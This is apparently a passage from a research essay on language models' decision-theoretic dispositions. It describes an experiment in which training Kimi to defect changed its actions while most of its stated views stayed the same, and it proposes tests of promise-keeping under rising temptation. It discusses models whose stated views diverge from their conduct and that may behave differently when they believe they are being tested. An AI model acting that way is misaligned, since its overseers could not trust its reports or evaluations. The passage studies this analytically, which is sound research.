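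Training converged after 70 steps, but about two thirds of the attitude answers that had agreed only with EDT still did. A model can therefore keep endorsing a theory after being trained to act against it. Someone who relied on its answers would learn late, or not at all, that its behavior had changed.

These results compare Kimi with itself before training, so they show that its views changed but not that the reward for defecting caused the change. Extra practice with puzzles about copies might have had some effect whatever the researchers rewarded. Training a second copy of Kimi on the same prompts, but rewarding it for cooperating, would help to separate the effect of the reward from the effect of practice. The researchers designed the experiment to produce the effect with as few resources as possible. They think it very unlikely that companies train their models on games exactly like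 these, though more ordinary training with several agents might push models in the same direction, probably with a weaker and noisier effect. Companies might also be able to undo the effect by training models directly to hold the views they want.

### Testing endorsement against conduct

None of these studies tests whether a model acts on its endorsed decision theory as the temptation grows. The experiment on Kimi comes closest because it involves both choices and stated views, but it varied the training rather than the size of the temptation.

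Such a test would need a model that endorses FDT and a situation in which FDT and CDT disagree. A second model could play the driver, reading the first model's reasoning and deciding whether to trust it. The first model would make its own promise, and nobody would tell it to maximise its payout. The researchers would then raise T while keeping the driver's loss the same, for example by having her enemy offer the model increasing amounts to keep the fare. They would also have to offer something the model has been shown to work for in other settings, because a larger number in the prompt may not tempt it.

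Language models have one advantage over people as subjects for this test. Researchers can put a model in the traveller's position a thousand times, with no memory of earlier trials and a different bribe each time, which they can't do with a person. They can observe what the model does after heads and after tails, or at every fare from $1 to $1,000,000, instead of guessing what it would have done in other cases. The results show its real disposition only if it behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

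Even a perfect record would leave some doubt. If a model kept its promise in all of 100 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be almost 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With that failure rate, it would have only a 5% chance of winning Omega's reward in the game with 100 situations, where a single refusal loses everything. The trials would also cover only the temptations the researchers thought to include.
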